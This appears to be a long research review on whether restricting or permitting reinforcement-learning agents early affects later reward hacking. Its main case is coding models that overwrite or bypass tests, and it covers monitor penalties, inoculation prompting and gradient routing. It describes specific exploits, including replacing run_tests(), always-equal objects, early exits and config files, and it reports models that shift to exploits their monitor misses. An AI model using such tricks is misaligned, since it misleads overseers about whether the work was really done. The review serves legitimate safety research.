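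Growing to four groups beat training with one group or four groups throughout. Agents trained with one group learned quickly but levelled off at a low win rate because they couldn't position their units well. Agents that started with four groups struggled to find a winning strategy, especially when outnumbered. Those that grew into four groups learned to surround the enemy and attack from several sides at once. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the data sharing in step 3, performance fell in every scenario. Removing the inherited values in step 4 caused the most striking failure. Growing to eight groups or more made the final result slightly worse, so the best agents were still far from controlling each unit separately.

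A large action set can leave an agent idle, as happened in versions of two small control tasks, Acrobot and Mountain Car. The agent has to swing up a jointed arm or drive a weak car up a hill, with a small penalty for using force. The smallest action set allowed only full-strength pushes, and larger ones added gentler pushes. Agents that started with the largest set almost never found the goal and learned to save force instead, while those that started with only full-strength pushes found the goal and later learned to reach it with less force.

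### Handing over gradually

A small action set can also limit what the agent eventually achieves. *Mix & Match* (Czarnecki, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2018) compared a set of 9 actions with one of 756 in DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional first-person games. The agent learned faster with the small set but finished with a lower score.

Their solution is to train two policies together and let a mixture of them act:

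π_mix = (1 − α) × π_small + α × π_large

The large policy's weight, α, starts near zero, so the small policy makes almost all the choices at first. If α is 0.2 and, in some situation, the small policy moves forward 90% of the time and the large policy 40%, the mixture moves forward 80% of the time. The large policy can therefore learn from sensible attempts before it can produce them itself. A second training term penalises the large policy for differing from the small one. This term has weight 1 − α, so it disappears once the large policy is in full control.

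Czarnecki and colleagues set α by training ten copies of the agent in parallel. Occasionally, a weak copy replaced its network weights and settings with those of a clearly better one and moved α up or down by 0.05. Control passed to the large policy early in training. The mixture learned quickly and ended with a higher score than the agent trained with the large action set alone, so a brief constrained phase was enough to get the benefit.

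Farquhar and colleagues adapted this method to StarCraft and compared it with their own. It learned faster than theirs in the easiest scenario and reached the same level, but did worse in all the others. It often got stuck attacking head-on. They left out the parallel tuning of α, which may have put the adapted method at a disadvantage.

More recent results are mixed. Küble, Hüller and colleagues (2026), in *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation*, trained a simulated robot to find and map the objects in a room within 40 steps. Each action combined a rotation with a distance, and the curriculum used a mask to allow 16 combinations at first, then 48, 160 and finally 504. The program moved to the next stage when map coverage, reward and episode length had all stopped improving by more than 2%, or after 250 blocks of training at the latest.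 To get the robot to try the new actions, it doubled the bonus for varied behaviour after each expansion, then reduced it to normal over 20 blocks.

The curriculum's effect depended on how the policy chose its actions. One version picked a single action from the list of 504. With the curriculum, the share of objects it found in unfamiliar rooms fell from 92% to 86%, and its share of collision-free moves fell from 42% to 30%. Another version chose the rotation and the distance separately. With the curriculum, the share of objects it found rose from 91% to 93%, and its share of collision-free moves rose from 56% to 58%, with a larger safety gain during training. Results varied enough between runs that the differences in objects found could be due to chance.

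Küble and colleagues suggest that the single-list policy has to learn every combination separately, while the other version can reuse what it has learned about a distance with any rotation. That fits the StarCraft result, where performance collapsed if new actions didn't inherit values from old ones. The comparison was probably also somewhat unfair to the curriculum. The researchers tuned the training settings without it, and its three stages of up to 250 blocks each could leave only 250 of the 1,000 blocks for the full action set.

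### Adding only what the evidence supports

These curricula expand on a schedule or when the agent does well enough. Safe-set expansion instead adds an option once there is evidence that the option itself is safe. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced. SafeOpt starts with a few settings that the developers know are safe and uses a statistical model to estimate a likely range for the safety score of every other setting. It adds a setting to the safe set when the bottom of that range is above a threshold.

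The algorithm then usually chooses its next test by the rule described in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026). It considers the safe settings that might be the best and those that might help the safe set grow, and tests the one it is most uncertain about. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies a modified version of this rule to flying robots, starting from controller settings known to be safe.

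Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend the idea to an agent that has to travel between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the safety score can change by at most L per unit of distance. It counts a new state s as safe if some state s′ that is already in the safe set satisfies

l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

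where l(s′) is the lower bound on the known state's score, d is the distance between the two states and h is the threshold.

Suppose the safety threshold is 2 and the score can change by at most 1 per metre. A rover measures the score where it stands, and the model estimates it at between 5 and 7. A spot three metres away must score at least 5 − 3 = 2, so it joins the safe set. A spot four metres away might score only 1, so it stays out. The rover drives three metres and measures again, and the model gives a range of 4 to 5. Because 4 − 2 = 2, the rover can now add spots up to two metres further on, which lets it reach five metres from where it started.

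SafeMDP also requires a safe way into the new state and a safe way back, because a rover might drive into a crater without damage and then be unable to climb out. If the assumptions hold, the algorithm has a high probability of exploring everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state.

In a simulation of real Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable part of a 120-by-70-metre area. When the rover didn't check for a way back, it soon got stuck. A version that didn't try to expand the safe set stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. The simulation used less cautious settings than the proof requires, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

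This is the most principled way to decide when to relax, but it assumes that similar actions are similarly safe. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in driving, where a tiny change in steering can turn a safe pass into a crash. It is even less suited to a coding agent, since two commands that differ by one character can do completely different things. The algorithm also needs a measurable safety score, and it will add an exploit that the score misses to the safe set.

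### Raising the cost limit

Simmer, a method from *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), starts with a small safety budget and raises it to the final one, the opposite of the shrinking cost limits that Shperberg and colleagues tested. It starts small because agents tend to cause a burst of violations early in training, and the burst is smaller when the budget is smaller. Sootla and colleagues suspect that an agent with a tight budget quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe.

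With Simmer, the agent also sees how much of its budget remains. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 3, it sees 7 (ignoring discounting). This helps when two routes through a hazard each stay within the budget but switching between them midway would exceed it.

The simplest version changes the budget on a fixed schedule. Two others raise the budget when the agent's recent costs are well below it and lower it when they are well above. One of these uses a standard feedback controller, and the other learns by trial and error when to make each change. On a task in which a pendulum has to swing upright without entering a forbidden range of angles, both adaptive versions reduced the number of attempts that broke the limit.

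On Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues raised the cost budget of their Simmer agent from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The agent earned about the same return as the same base algorithm with a fixed budget, and it generally incurred less cost during training. But only the Simmer agent could see its remaining budget, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of raising the budget. On the pendulum task with a limit on average cost, seeing the remaining budget was enough to almost eliminate violations.

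Simmer doesn't remove the initial burst of violations, and it needs more training data because the agent learns a series of policies for different budgets. On one box-pushing task, some runs ended with a return of about 15 and others with about 5.

Shperberg and colleagues also used Safety Gym, and their falling limits produced higher returns than strict training. Rising limits mostly made training safer. The experiments used different algorithms and limits, so they can't show which order is better overall, but the results fit each side's argument.

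### Can the first constraints trap the learner?

The main objection to starting constrained is that the agent may get stuck in a poor policy. Hard resets alone produced a 0% success rate on Frozen Lake, and strict limits left agents standing still in RiverGrid. An adaptive curriculum can also stall if the agent never qualifies for the next stage.

In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão (2025) trained agents on a series of maps with increasingly difficult hazards, moving each agent on when it could reach the goal at an acceptable cost. With one algorithm, this adaptive curriculum reduced the total amount by which agents exceeded the cost limit during training, but they earned slightly less reward. With two others, some agents never reached the final map. The cost limit stayed at 5 throughout, so the curriculum varied only the difficulty of the maps.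 Toonen and Simão leave changing the limit to future work.

Advocates of a constrained start can reply that most of these failures came from keeping the restriction for too long or choosing a bad one. In Lunar Lander, StarCraft and DeepMind Lab, the most restricted agents levelled off at a low score, and the agents whose restrictions loosened went on to do much better. The same studies also suggest ways to avoid the trap:

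- The first restriction should leave the task solvable, which Simmer explicitly assumes for every budget it uses. The soft resets on Frozen Lake did this, while the hard resets made the goal too difficult to find.
- The agent can start learning about the larger action set before it gets to use it, as in StarCraft.
- A deadline can force the next stage, as it did for the mapping robot, and extra exploration can follow each expansion.

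Safe-set expansion has a version of the problem that better scheduling can't fix. If an unsafe region surrounds the known safe states, the algorithm will never find a better option beyond it. The guarantee covers only what the agent can reach safely. Even within that region, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows that a search focused on finding the best setting can stop expanding the safe set before it includes that setting. The paper's remedy is to alternate between expanding the set and searching within it for the best setting.

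Some inertia would be useful when a loophole is known, because a developer would want a coding agent to stay in the habit of fixing bugs honestly. But the methods for escaping a trap can lead the agent to an exploit as well as to a better strategy. Extra exploration after the action set expands makes the agent more likely to try both. Tuning α by reward shifts control to the larger action set sooner if that set contains an exploit that earns a high reward. And if new actions inherit the values of old ones, the agent might initially value editing a test as much as editing any other file.

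### What happened after the restrictions came off

None of these studies tested for exploits after relaxing the constraints. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues came closest by removing the teacher and counting how often the trained students failed. But falling into a lake earned the students nothing, so they had no reason to do it on purpose, unlike an agent that can earn reward by editing its tests.

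In the StarCraft and DeepMind Lab experiments, the larger action sets led to higher reward, and the researchers could reasonably count that as success because the reward closely matched the task. With a flawed reward, an agent could also get higher reward by finding an exploit among its new actions.

A developer can sometimes avoid the risk by relaxing only the restrictions that hold back honest work. A coding agent could start with a few simple editing tools and gain more as it improves, while its tests stay locked throughout. That doesn't help if the finished agent has to write tests, because it will then have access to them. These experiments don't show whether a constrained start would make such an agent less likely to cheat.

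## The case that the training signal matters more than the order

A third view is that order matters less than whether training marks the exploit as unwanted while the policy can still use it. On this view, either order fails if the exploit is only absent or blocked. Locking the tests gives the policy no training signal about the exploit, and a patch may discourage the exploit only on the patched tasks, as it did for the model that Lu and colleagues trained.

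Penalising the exploit is the obvious way to do this. Two newer methods, inoculation prompting and gradient routing, leave the exploit's reward unchanged and are meant to control what the policy learns from it.

### Penalising or discarding detected exploits

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper, presents a benchmark for comparing such methods. In its coding environment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems, and a function named run_tests() checks each solution. If the model writes its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one, so an empty function passes every test. A correct solution earns 3 points, and usable code earns another 0.5 even if it is wrong.

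Before training, the model tried this trick in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. When the loophole was open during training, the model found the trick within about 100 steps in every run, and the finished models used it on about 79% of test problems. Models trained with the loophole closed almost never used the trick when the loophole was later opened. This is some evidence against the third view, because nothing in their training had marked the trick as unwanted. However, the models were not trained further during this test, and a model that has never found the trick could still learn it once training resumes.

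The benchmark's early coding experiments used three runs per method to compare two uses of a monitor, a program that labels each attempt as an exploit or not. A penalty subtracts 3 points from a flagged attempt, while screening drops the attempt so that the policy learns nothing from it.

With a perfect monitor, both methods worked. Exploitation ended at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening, and both sets of models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. With imperfect monitors, penalties suppressed the exploit better. Across all the monitors, exploitation passed 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. But inaccurate monitors reduced coding performance, and penalties reduced it more. At equal monitor accuracy, screened models solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems, probably because a false alarm under screening only discards a legitimate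 attempt, while under a penalty it discourages good code.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) use expected rewards to explain when a penalty is enough. Suppose the monitor is right 90% of the time. A caught exploit earns 0.5 and a missed one earns 3.5, so exploiting earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, they earn more, averaging 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, where the last term is the reward lost to false alarms.

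The same arithmetic gives a general rule for this penalty. If the monitor errs at random with probability e, and honest attempts succeed with probability q, honest work pays better only when

q > 2e

With a 10% error rate, the model has to solve more than 20% of the problems honestly, which is roughly its success rate before training. At 30%, it has to solve more than 60%. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but each false alarm then takes away more reward. The same monitor and penalty could therefore fail with an unskilled policy but work with a more skilled one, so order still matters somewhat.

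Wong and colleagues repeated the coding experiments with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps, and the results were less encouraging. They tried two realistic monitors, a language model acting as judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations). With a standard penalty from either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated monitors that made random errors worked at least as well, despite being no more accurate. In both rounds of experiments, the model learned to exploit the monitor's flaws in some runs. Wong and colleagues recommend screening rather than penalties when the monitor is a probe.

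The probes also differed in their training data, with the earlier ones trained on examples of the test-overwriting exploit and the later ones on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from three earlier runs, its penalty suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. Having examples of the exploit in advance probably explains part of the gap between the two rounds.

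The strength of the penalty also mattered. Small penalties, and monitors that rarely flagged anything, didn't reduce hacking. With the strongest version, which doubled the penalty and scaled it to the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving wrong answers. In an environment where the model writes biographies and can score well by inventing facts, a standard judge penalty had no effect, but combining a more capable judge, a lower threshold and an easier dataset cut the hacking rate by 86 percentage points. Still, Wong and colleagues found no method that fully stopped hacking without reducing performance.

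Computing costs are modest at this scale. Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, a funding page for the first round, lists $7,909 for rented processors and calls to the judge.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

Inoculation prompting adds a statement to the training prompts that requests or permits the exploit, then removes it before the model is used. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In one experiment, every example cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test, and the added instruction asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs.

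The idea is that the instruction already makes cheating likely, so training on the examples changes the model's behaviour less under ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tested, the model solved more problems after training than before, even though all its training examples showed cheating.

The wording of the instruction matters a lot. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that draws out the most unwanted behaviour from the model before it is trained. In the four cases where they could measure it, the correlation between how much unwanted behaviour an instruction drew out and how much protection it gave ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But in an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit.

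*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tried the method in reinforcement learning. The model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number once. For 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98, it could answer 44 + 19 + 35. It returns one file with the answer and one with the test, and earns the proxy reward if the returned test passes, so it can earn that reward by rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate check of the arithmetic provides the gold reward.

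Khalifa and colleagues first trained their models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made cheating common, and one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated in over 96% of its final evaluation.

To inoculate the models, researchers added a sentence to the training prompt saying that the environment had a loophole and that the model could override the test. Two models exploited the loophole in nearly 100% of training attempts. When the researchers removed the sentence, exploitation almost disappeared, although the loophole was still open. This is strong evidence that a policy can use an exploit constantly in training and still not use it by default. For the permissive-first argument, this means that early freedom need not be harmful if the prompt explains the exploit.

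With this method, however, the gold reward fell early in training and only partly recovered. Penalties preserved honest performance better and reduced exploitation on other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the share of apparently successful solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased. Forbidding the exploit in the prompt worked badly. The stricter of two such warnings reduced cheating but drove the gold reward to zero.

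Inoculation gave weaker and more variable protection in the workshop benchmark's coding environment. After training, some models rarely cheated when prompted without the statement, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The statement that protected best also reduced coding performance most. The two experiments used different loopholes and models, and the Countdown-Code models had seen a few cheating examples beforehand, so it's hard to say which difference mattered. The variation between the benchmark's runs is a good reason not to rely on the cleaner Countdown-Code result.

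Inoculation can also leave a model with an exploit that a cue triggers. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on coding examples that hard-coded test answers, using inoculation and some clean examples. The model then hard-coded answers about 5% of the time under prompts that didn't ask for this, but about 76% of the time when the prompt included the inoculation statement or a similar one. Before fine-tuning, the same statements produced hard-coding about 32% of the time, so the training apparently strengthened the exploit while keeping it rare under ordinary prompts.

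Their remedy replaces the English statement with an invented token that users can't type, and removes the token after training. The rate under the English statements then fell to about 30%, close to the original model's. They conclude from this and other tests that the method hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. Developers already use ordinary inoculation despite this weakness. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used it in some high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

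The cue doesn't have to match the statement closely. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which training on narrow bad behaviour can lead to wider misbehaviour. After inoculation, prompts that resembled the original statement in form could bring the misbehaviour back, even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when the models trained on their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning, but it didn't vanish. A test under ordinary prompts would therefore underestimate an inoculated policy's latent tendency to exploit.

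### Confining the exploit to parameters that can be deleted

Gradient routing tries to remove the exploit itself. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, call their version GRAFT. It works as follows:

1. The program freezes the original model and adds two small groups of new neurons to every layer, a retain group and a forget group.
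2. The model attempts the tasks with both groups switched on, and exploits earn their usual reward.
3. A monitor looks for exploits. Attempts it doesn't flag update both groups. Attempts it flags update only the forget group, at double strength.
4. Alongside this, the retain group trains alone on some other attempts, so that the model still works without the forget group. These usually come from an anchor environment, a similar set of tasks with no known loophole.
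5. After training, the developer deletes the forget group.

The monitor determines where the model stores what it learns but doesn't change the reward. The policy therefore gets no extra reward by switching to an exploit the monitor can't detect.

Ward and colleagues tested this on Countdown-Code with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and a deliberately limited monitor. The monitor caught every attempt to replace the test with one that always passes, but missed other exploits, such as deleting the rule that each number must appear once. With a penalty, the model stopped using the exploit the monitor could catch and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts, so a developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

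With gradient routing, the model used the visible exploit in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget group, it exploited the loopholes in only 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its solve rate in a version with no loophole was also about 16 percentage points higher. When the program updated both groups on every attempt and then deleted one, exploitation stayed at about 22%, so the low rate depended on the routing.

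Ward and colleagues then gave the finished models two other sets of coding problems with editable tests. The table shows how often each model exploited the tests.

| Training method in Countdown-Code | Exploits on LeetCode problems | Exploits on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 12% | 1% |
| No intervention | 63% | 29% |
| Penalty | 39% | 7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 25% | 6% |
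| Gradient routing | 10% | 1% |

This comes close to measuring the models' latent tendency to exploit loopholes, because the loopholes were open and no monitor affected the models' behaviour. Only gradient routing brought exploitation back to its original level on both sets. But it had an advantage on LeetCode, since its anchor environment used LeetCode problems without a loophole. The penalty and inoculation results also come from only three runs each and vary widely.

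A larger experiment used supervised fine-tuning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts at multi-step coding tasks. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and the program sent only a fifth of those to the forget group alone. After the forget group was deleted, the model didn't cheat on any of 99 tasks even when the prompt told it to, while the untrained model cheated on about 30%. This was a single training run, and the model couldn't discover new exploits because it trained on fixed examples.

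The extra neurons added less than 1% to the size of the eight-billion-parameter model, so storage is a minor concern. The bigger risk is losing useful skills along with the exploit. When Africa and Holmes applied GRAFT to a Gemma model trained on coding examples, it wrote correct code 32% of the time, compared with 67% after inoculation. Gradient routing can also fail if the policy starts exploiting every task, because the retain group then has no honest attempts to learn from.

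### Does the developer have to know about the exploit?

Each method needs some information about the exploit, but in a different form. A penalty needs a monitor that catches most exploiting attempts. This is easy in Countdown-Code, because every exploit changes a part of the files that the model should leave alone, so a simple comparison can detect it. Inoculation needs no labels for individual attempts, but someone has to know roughly what behaviour to describe. Gradient routing can work with a small sample of flagged exploits. In toy environments, it often reduced exploitation substantially even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the exploits it could recognise.

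That tolerance has limits, because learning from the detected exploits has to affect the undetected ones too. In one toy environment, the model earned extra reward for adding certain words to its answers to sums. When Ward and colleagues swapped which words the monitor could detect, the final exploitation rate rose to about 60%. They also chose environments where penalties fail, so their results don't show how often gradient routing would be better in practice.

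None of the methods would help much with an exploit that no monitor flags and nobody has thought to describe, such as the wrong formula that happened to pass on the inputs 3 and 7. The third view is therefore incomplete as advice, because a developer can't mark an exploit as unwanted without some way to recognise it.

There is also evidence that marking the exploit isn't always necessary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that discourages training from changing how the model predicts the words of the prompt, while leaving its answers free to change. Without altering the reward or the environment, the method kept exploitation below 3% across three tasks where ordinary training reached as much as 100%. Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before reinforcement learning began. They also got almost no exploitation, and the highest gold reward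 of any method they compared, even though the loophole stayed open and exploiting it still earned full reward.

Easier problems also reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues compared datasets on which the model initially solved 20%, 38% or 49% of problems. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems prevented some hacking rather than only delaying it.

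These results count against the strong claim that only the signal about the exploit matters. The policy's earlier learned behavior and its chance of succeeding without the exploit also matter, and a constrained start could change both.

### Using these methods with either order

All three methods learn from attempts that use the exploit, so they can do nothing about it while a mask or a locked folder prevents those attempts. They have to be ready when the restriction lifts in constrained-first training, and should be running before the policy finds the exploit in permissive-first training. The experiments above didn't open or close the loophole partway through a run, so we can only infer how well the combinations work.

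A penalty probably works best after a constrained start. The developer could keep the tests locked until the model's honest success rate is well above twice the monitor's error rate, then unlock them with the penalty active. In a permissive-first run, adding the penalty can be the tightening step. But if the developer adds it only after the exploit has become the model's main strategy, the honest success rate may have fallen, as it did for some of the Countdown-Code models, and the same penalty could then be too small.

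Inoculation suits a permissive first phase. The developer includes the statement while the loophole is open and removes it when closing the loophole. Inoculation is less useful against an exploit that the developer discovers late, because the policy has already learned to use it under ordinary prompts. Restarting from an earlier version of the model would then be safer than adding the statement. After a constrained start, the developer would add the statement when unlocking the tests, so the policy would have practised honest work under ordinary prompts and the exploit only under the special one.

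Gradient routing needs the exploit to be available, but locked tasks can serve as its anchor environment. Locked tasks also keep supplying honest attempts if the policy begins to exploit every unlocked task. In a version of Countdown-Code where half the tasks were locked and labeled as such in their prompts, all the methods Ward and colleagues tested reached similar honest performance, and inoculation prevented exploitation as well as gradient routing did. Mixing locked and unlocked tasks throughout training may therefore work better than training on either kind first.

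## Does closing a loophole remove the learned exploit or only stop its use?

Permissive-first training ends with the loophole closed, but by then the policy may have used it thousands of times. If closing the loophole also removes what the policy learned, the early freedom did little harm. If it only stops the policy from using the exploit, the model will appear well-behaved but could soon resume exploiting once a loophole opens. On RiverGrid's second map, the agent's early habit was visible because it kept crossing the river after the limit tightened, but an exploit that no longer earns reward could persist without affecting any score.

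### Switching the reward partway through training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested this on a coding model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. The model trained on 3,200 competition programming problems. Its proxy reward was the share of an incomplete set of tests that its program passed, and the gold reward used the complete set. Three families of exploit worked on the proxy:

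- The program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds.
- It could exit before a test had the chance to fail.
- It could add a configuration file that changes how the testing tool behaves.

An attempt counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the gold tests. In the original run, hacking became established at about step 164, when the hack rate reached 25% and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. The hack rate later levelled off near 65%.

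Beigi and colleagues also measured how well the model understood the exploits, whether or not it used them. They showed each saved copy of the model the same set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a way it could pass the tests while failing the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The elicited score is the share of hacked solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4.

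At about step 180, the hack rate was 40% and the elicited score was 0.74. The researchers then copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards, without telling the copies that the rewards had changed.

Under the gold reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%. The share of attempts that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49%. But the elicited score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps of gold reward, the researchers switched back to the original proxy, and hacking became established again within 22 steps.

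In three other copies, they blocked two families of exploit and left a different one open each time. This redirected the cheating to the open family instead of ending it, as a partial patch had with the StarCraft II agents. After 60 steps, the model used the equality trick in 61% of attempts where it was available, the configuration file in 54% and the early exit in 49%. The model got better at explaining the remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using that exploit more.

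Blocking all three families left the elicited score at 0.73. Only a random reward lowered it, from 0.74 to about 0.15 over 70 steps. A random reward teaches the model nothing about programming, so it isn't a practical remedy. The drop could reflect general damage to the model rather than selective forgetting. The researchers reopened the loopholes only for the copy trained on gold reward, so we don't know how quickly the randomly rewarded copy would have started hacking again.

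The timing is also bad for permissive-first training. In the original run, the model's ability to explain exploits passed the researchers' threshold at about step 103, about 60 steps before hacking became established. A developer who waits for frequent cheating before tightening the rules will probably act after the model has learned how the exploit works.

The model's assessments of its hacked solutions changed over the same period. At step 40, it described them as correct 82% of the time. By step 200, it described them as failing the task 74% of the time. An early patch would therefore close the loophole before the model usually identified the exploit as a failure, and a late patch would close it afterward. Beigi and colleagues switched the reward at only one point, so their experiment can't show whether an earlier patch would have worked better.

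### Why the exploit could survive honest training

Suppose training compares attempts in groups of 16, as it did in Lu and colleagues' work. At a hack rate of 40%, almost every group contains a hack, and the gold reward discourages it. At 3%, about 61% of groups contain no hack and so give no direct signal against hacking. The training pressure against the exploit therefore weakens as it becomes rare. The gold reward also doesn't penalize knowledge of how tests work, since that knowledge can help the model write correct programs.

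The remaining 3% may explain much of the rebound, because a policy that still hacks occasionally can return to frequent hacking faster than one that first has to discover the exploit. Once the proxy returns, about 39% of groups of 16 contain at least one hack, so training can reinforce hacking immediately. The untrained model may have started much lower. In the workshop benchmark on test overwriting, for example, the untrained model tried to overwrite tests in fewer than one attempt in a thousand, which would put a hack in fewer than 2% of groups of 16.

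This would still be a lasting effect of the permissive phase, but it would suggest a different remedy. If the problem is the occasional remaining hack, a developer could train longer on gold reward or focus on penalizing those hacks, but neither would necessarily help if the problem is what the model knows.

### What does the elicited score measure?

A high elicited score doesn't show that a model is inclined to cheat. A good programmer who would never use these tricks could explain why a suspicious solution might pass a weak set of tests, and the third question encourages the model to look for a flaw. When Beigi and colleagues repeated the training with other models, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, but hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size.

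However, the score predicts cheating when the reward allows it. Among copies of the model that were hacking less than 5% of the time, those with low scores were still at about 5% after another 20 steps, while those with high scores had reached 37%.

The researchers also found patterns in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities, and removed those patterns while the model worked. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on a separate coding test dropped only from 61% to 59%, so the model seems to use these abilities when it hacks. Removing the patterns also increased ordinary failures, so it is less useful as a treatment than the coding result alone might suggest.

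I therefore treat the stable 0.73 as evidence that the policy kept its ability to exploit the tests under the gold reward. The fast rebound is better evidence about its tendency to use that ability, because it shows what the policy did when cheating was rewarded again.

### Is 164 steps the right comparison?

Beigi and colleagues describe the rebound as about 7.5 times faster than the original learning, because it took 22 steps instead of 164. Some of the speed-up could come from general practice at writing competition programs. The original learning started from a model with no reinforcement learning on these problems. The model that rebounded had already trained for about 260 steps, 180 on the proxy and 80 on gold reward, and had probably learned a lot about what makes these programs pass.

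The necessary control is a model that trains on gold reward for the same 260 steps and then meets the exploitable tests for the first time. If that model also took about 22 steps to start hacking, the earlier cheating would explain none of the speed-up, but if it took much longer, the cheating would explain at least some of it. Beigi and colleagues list training in a hardened environment, where the exploits don't work, among their conditions. But they report no run in which a model trained there later gets access to the loopholes, so those runs don't supply this control.

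The original run gives a rough estimate of how long the control model would take to start hacking. In that run, the model learned to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict the tests' verdict at 47, and to explain exploits at 103. If honest practice taught the control model the first two abilities and the rest of the process took as long as before, it would need another 117 steps to start hacking. If honest practice also taught it to explain exploits, it would need about 61. Both figures are well above 22, so I doubt that general practice explains the whole speed-up.

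That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Once a model programs well, it may pick up an exploit much faster than these intervals suggest. But it also earns more reward without cheating, which reduces the advantage of cheating and could make it learn the exploit more slowly.

Wu and Tang (2026) come closest to providing the missing control in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems without letting them change the test function. When given write access to the tests after training, the models hacked 2.5% and 1.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% and 78.9% in the same evaluation for models that had write access throughout training.

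As in the workshop benchmark, models trained with the tests locked showed little immediate tendency to cheat, but Wu and Tang didn't continue training them to see how quickly they would learn the exploit.

The comparison also shows the limits of checking a finished model only once. The copy that Beigi and colleagues trained on gold reward hacked in about 3% of its attempts, about as often as the models that had never had write access. That 3% counts attempts that would have fooled the original proxy, so stricter scoring doesn't explain the low rate. Yet after 22 more training steps on the exploitable tests, the model cheated in a quarter of its attempts.

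Gold reward still did much better than the patches Lu and colleagues used. After those patches, their model hacked in about 86% of attempts on unpatched tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that gold reward made every known exploit fail on every training problem. A patch that closes one weakness in one task gives the model less reason to behave differently on other tasks.

### Patching a hundred times

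A single switch to gold reward is the best case for tightening, since developers usually have to patch loopholes as they find them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, automated this process in simulations of real-world rules. The model writes a plan for someone who has to follow the rules, and a simulator scores the outcome. In one simulation, the model plans cheap travel under an airline's ticket conditions. One exploit is to buy a cheaper ticket that connects through the real destination, then skip the last flight.

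After each round of training, a program turns every successful loophole into a written rule and adds it to the prompt. A plan that breaks one of these rules earns no reward. Most runs lasted 10 rounds, but the researchers extended five to 100.

| Rules | Distinct loopholes found | Patches by the end | Round with the highest score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
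| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The best scores came in the first half of training, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Liu and colleagues report that later plans often kept the same underlying exploit in more compliant wording, as in the drug patent and credit card simulations. They attribute this to many patches banning the visible form of an exploit without fixing the weakness behind it. Similarly, a rule against editing test files would still let a coding agent replace the command that runs them.

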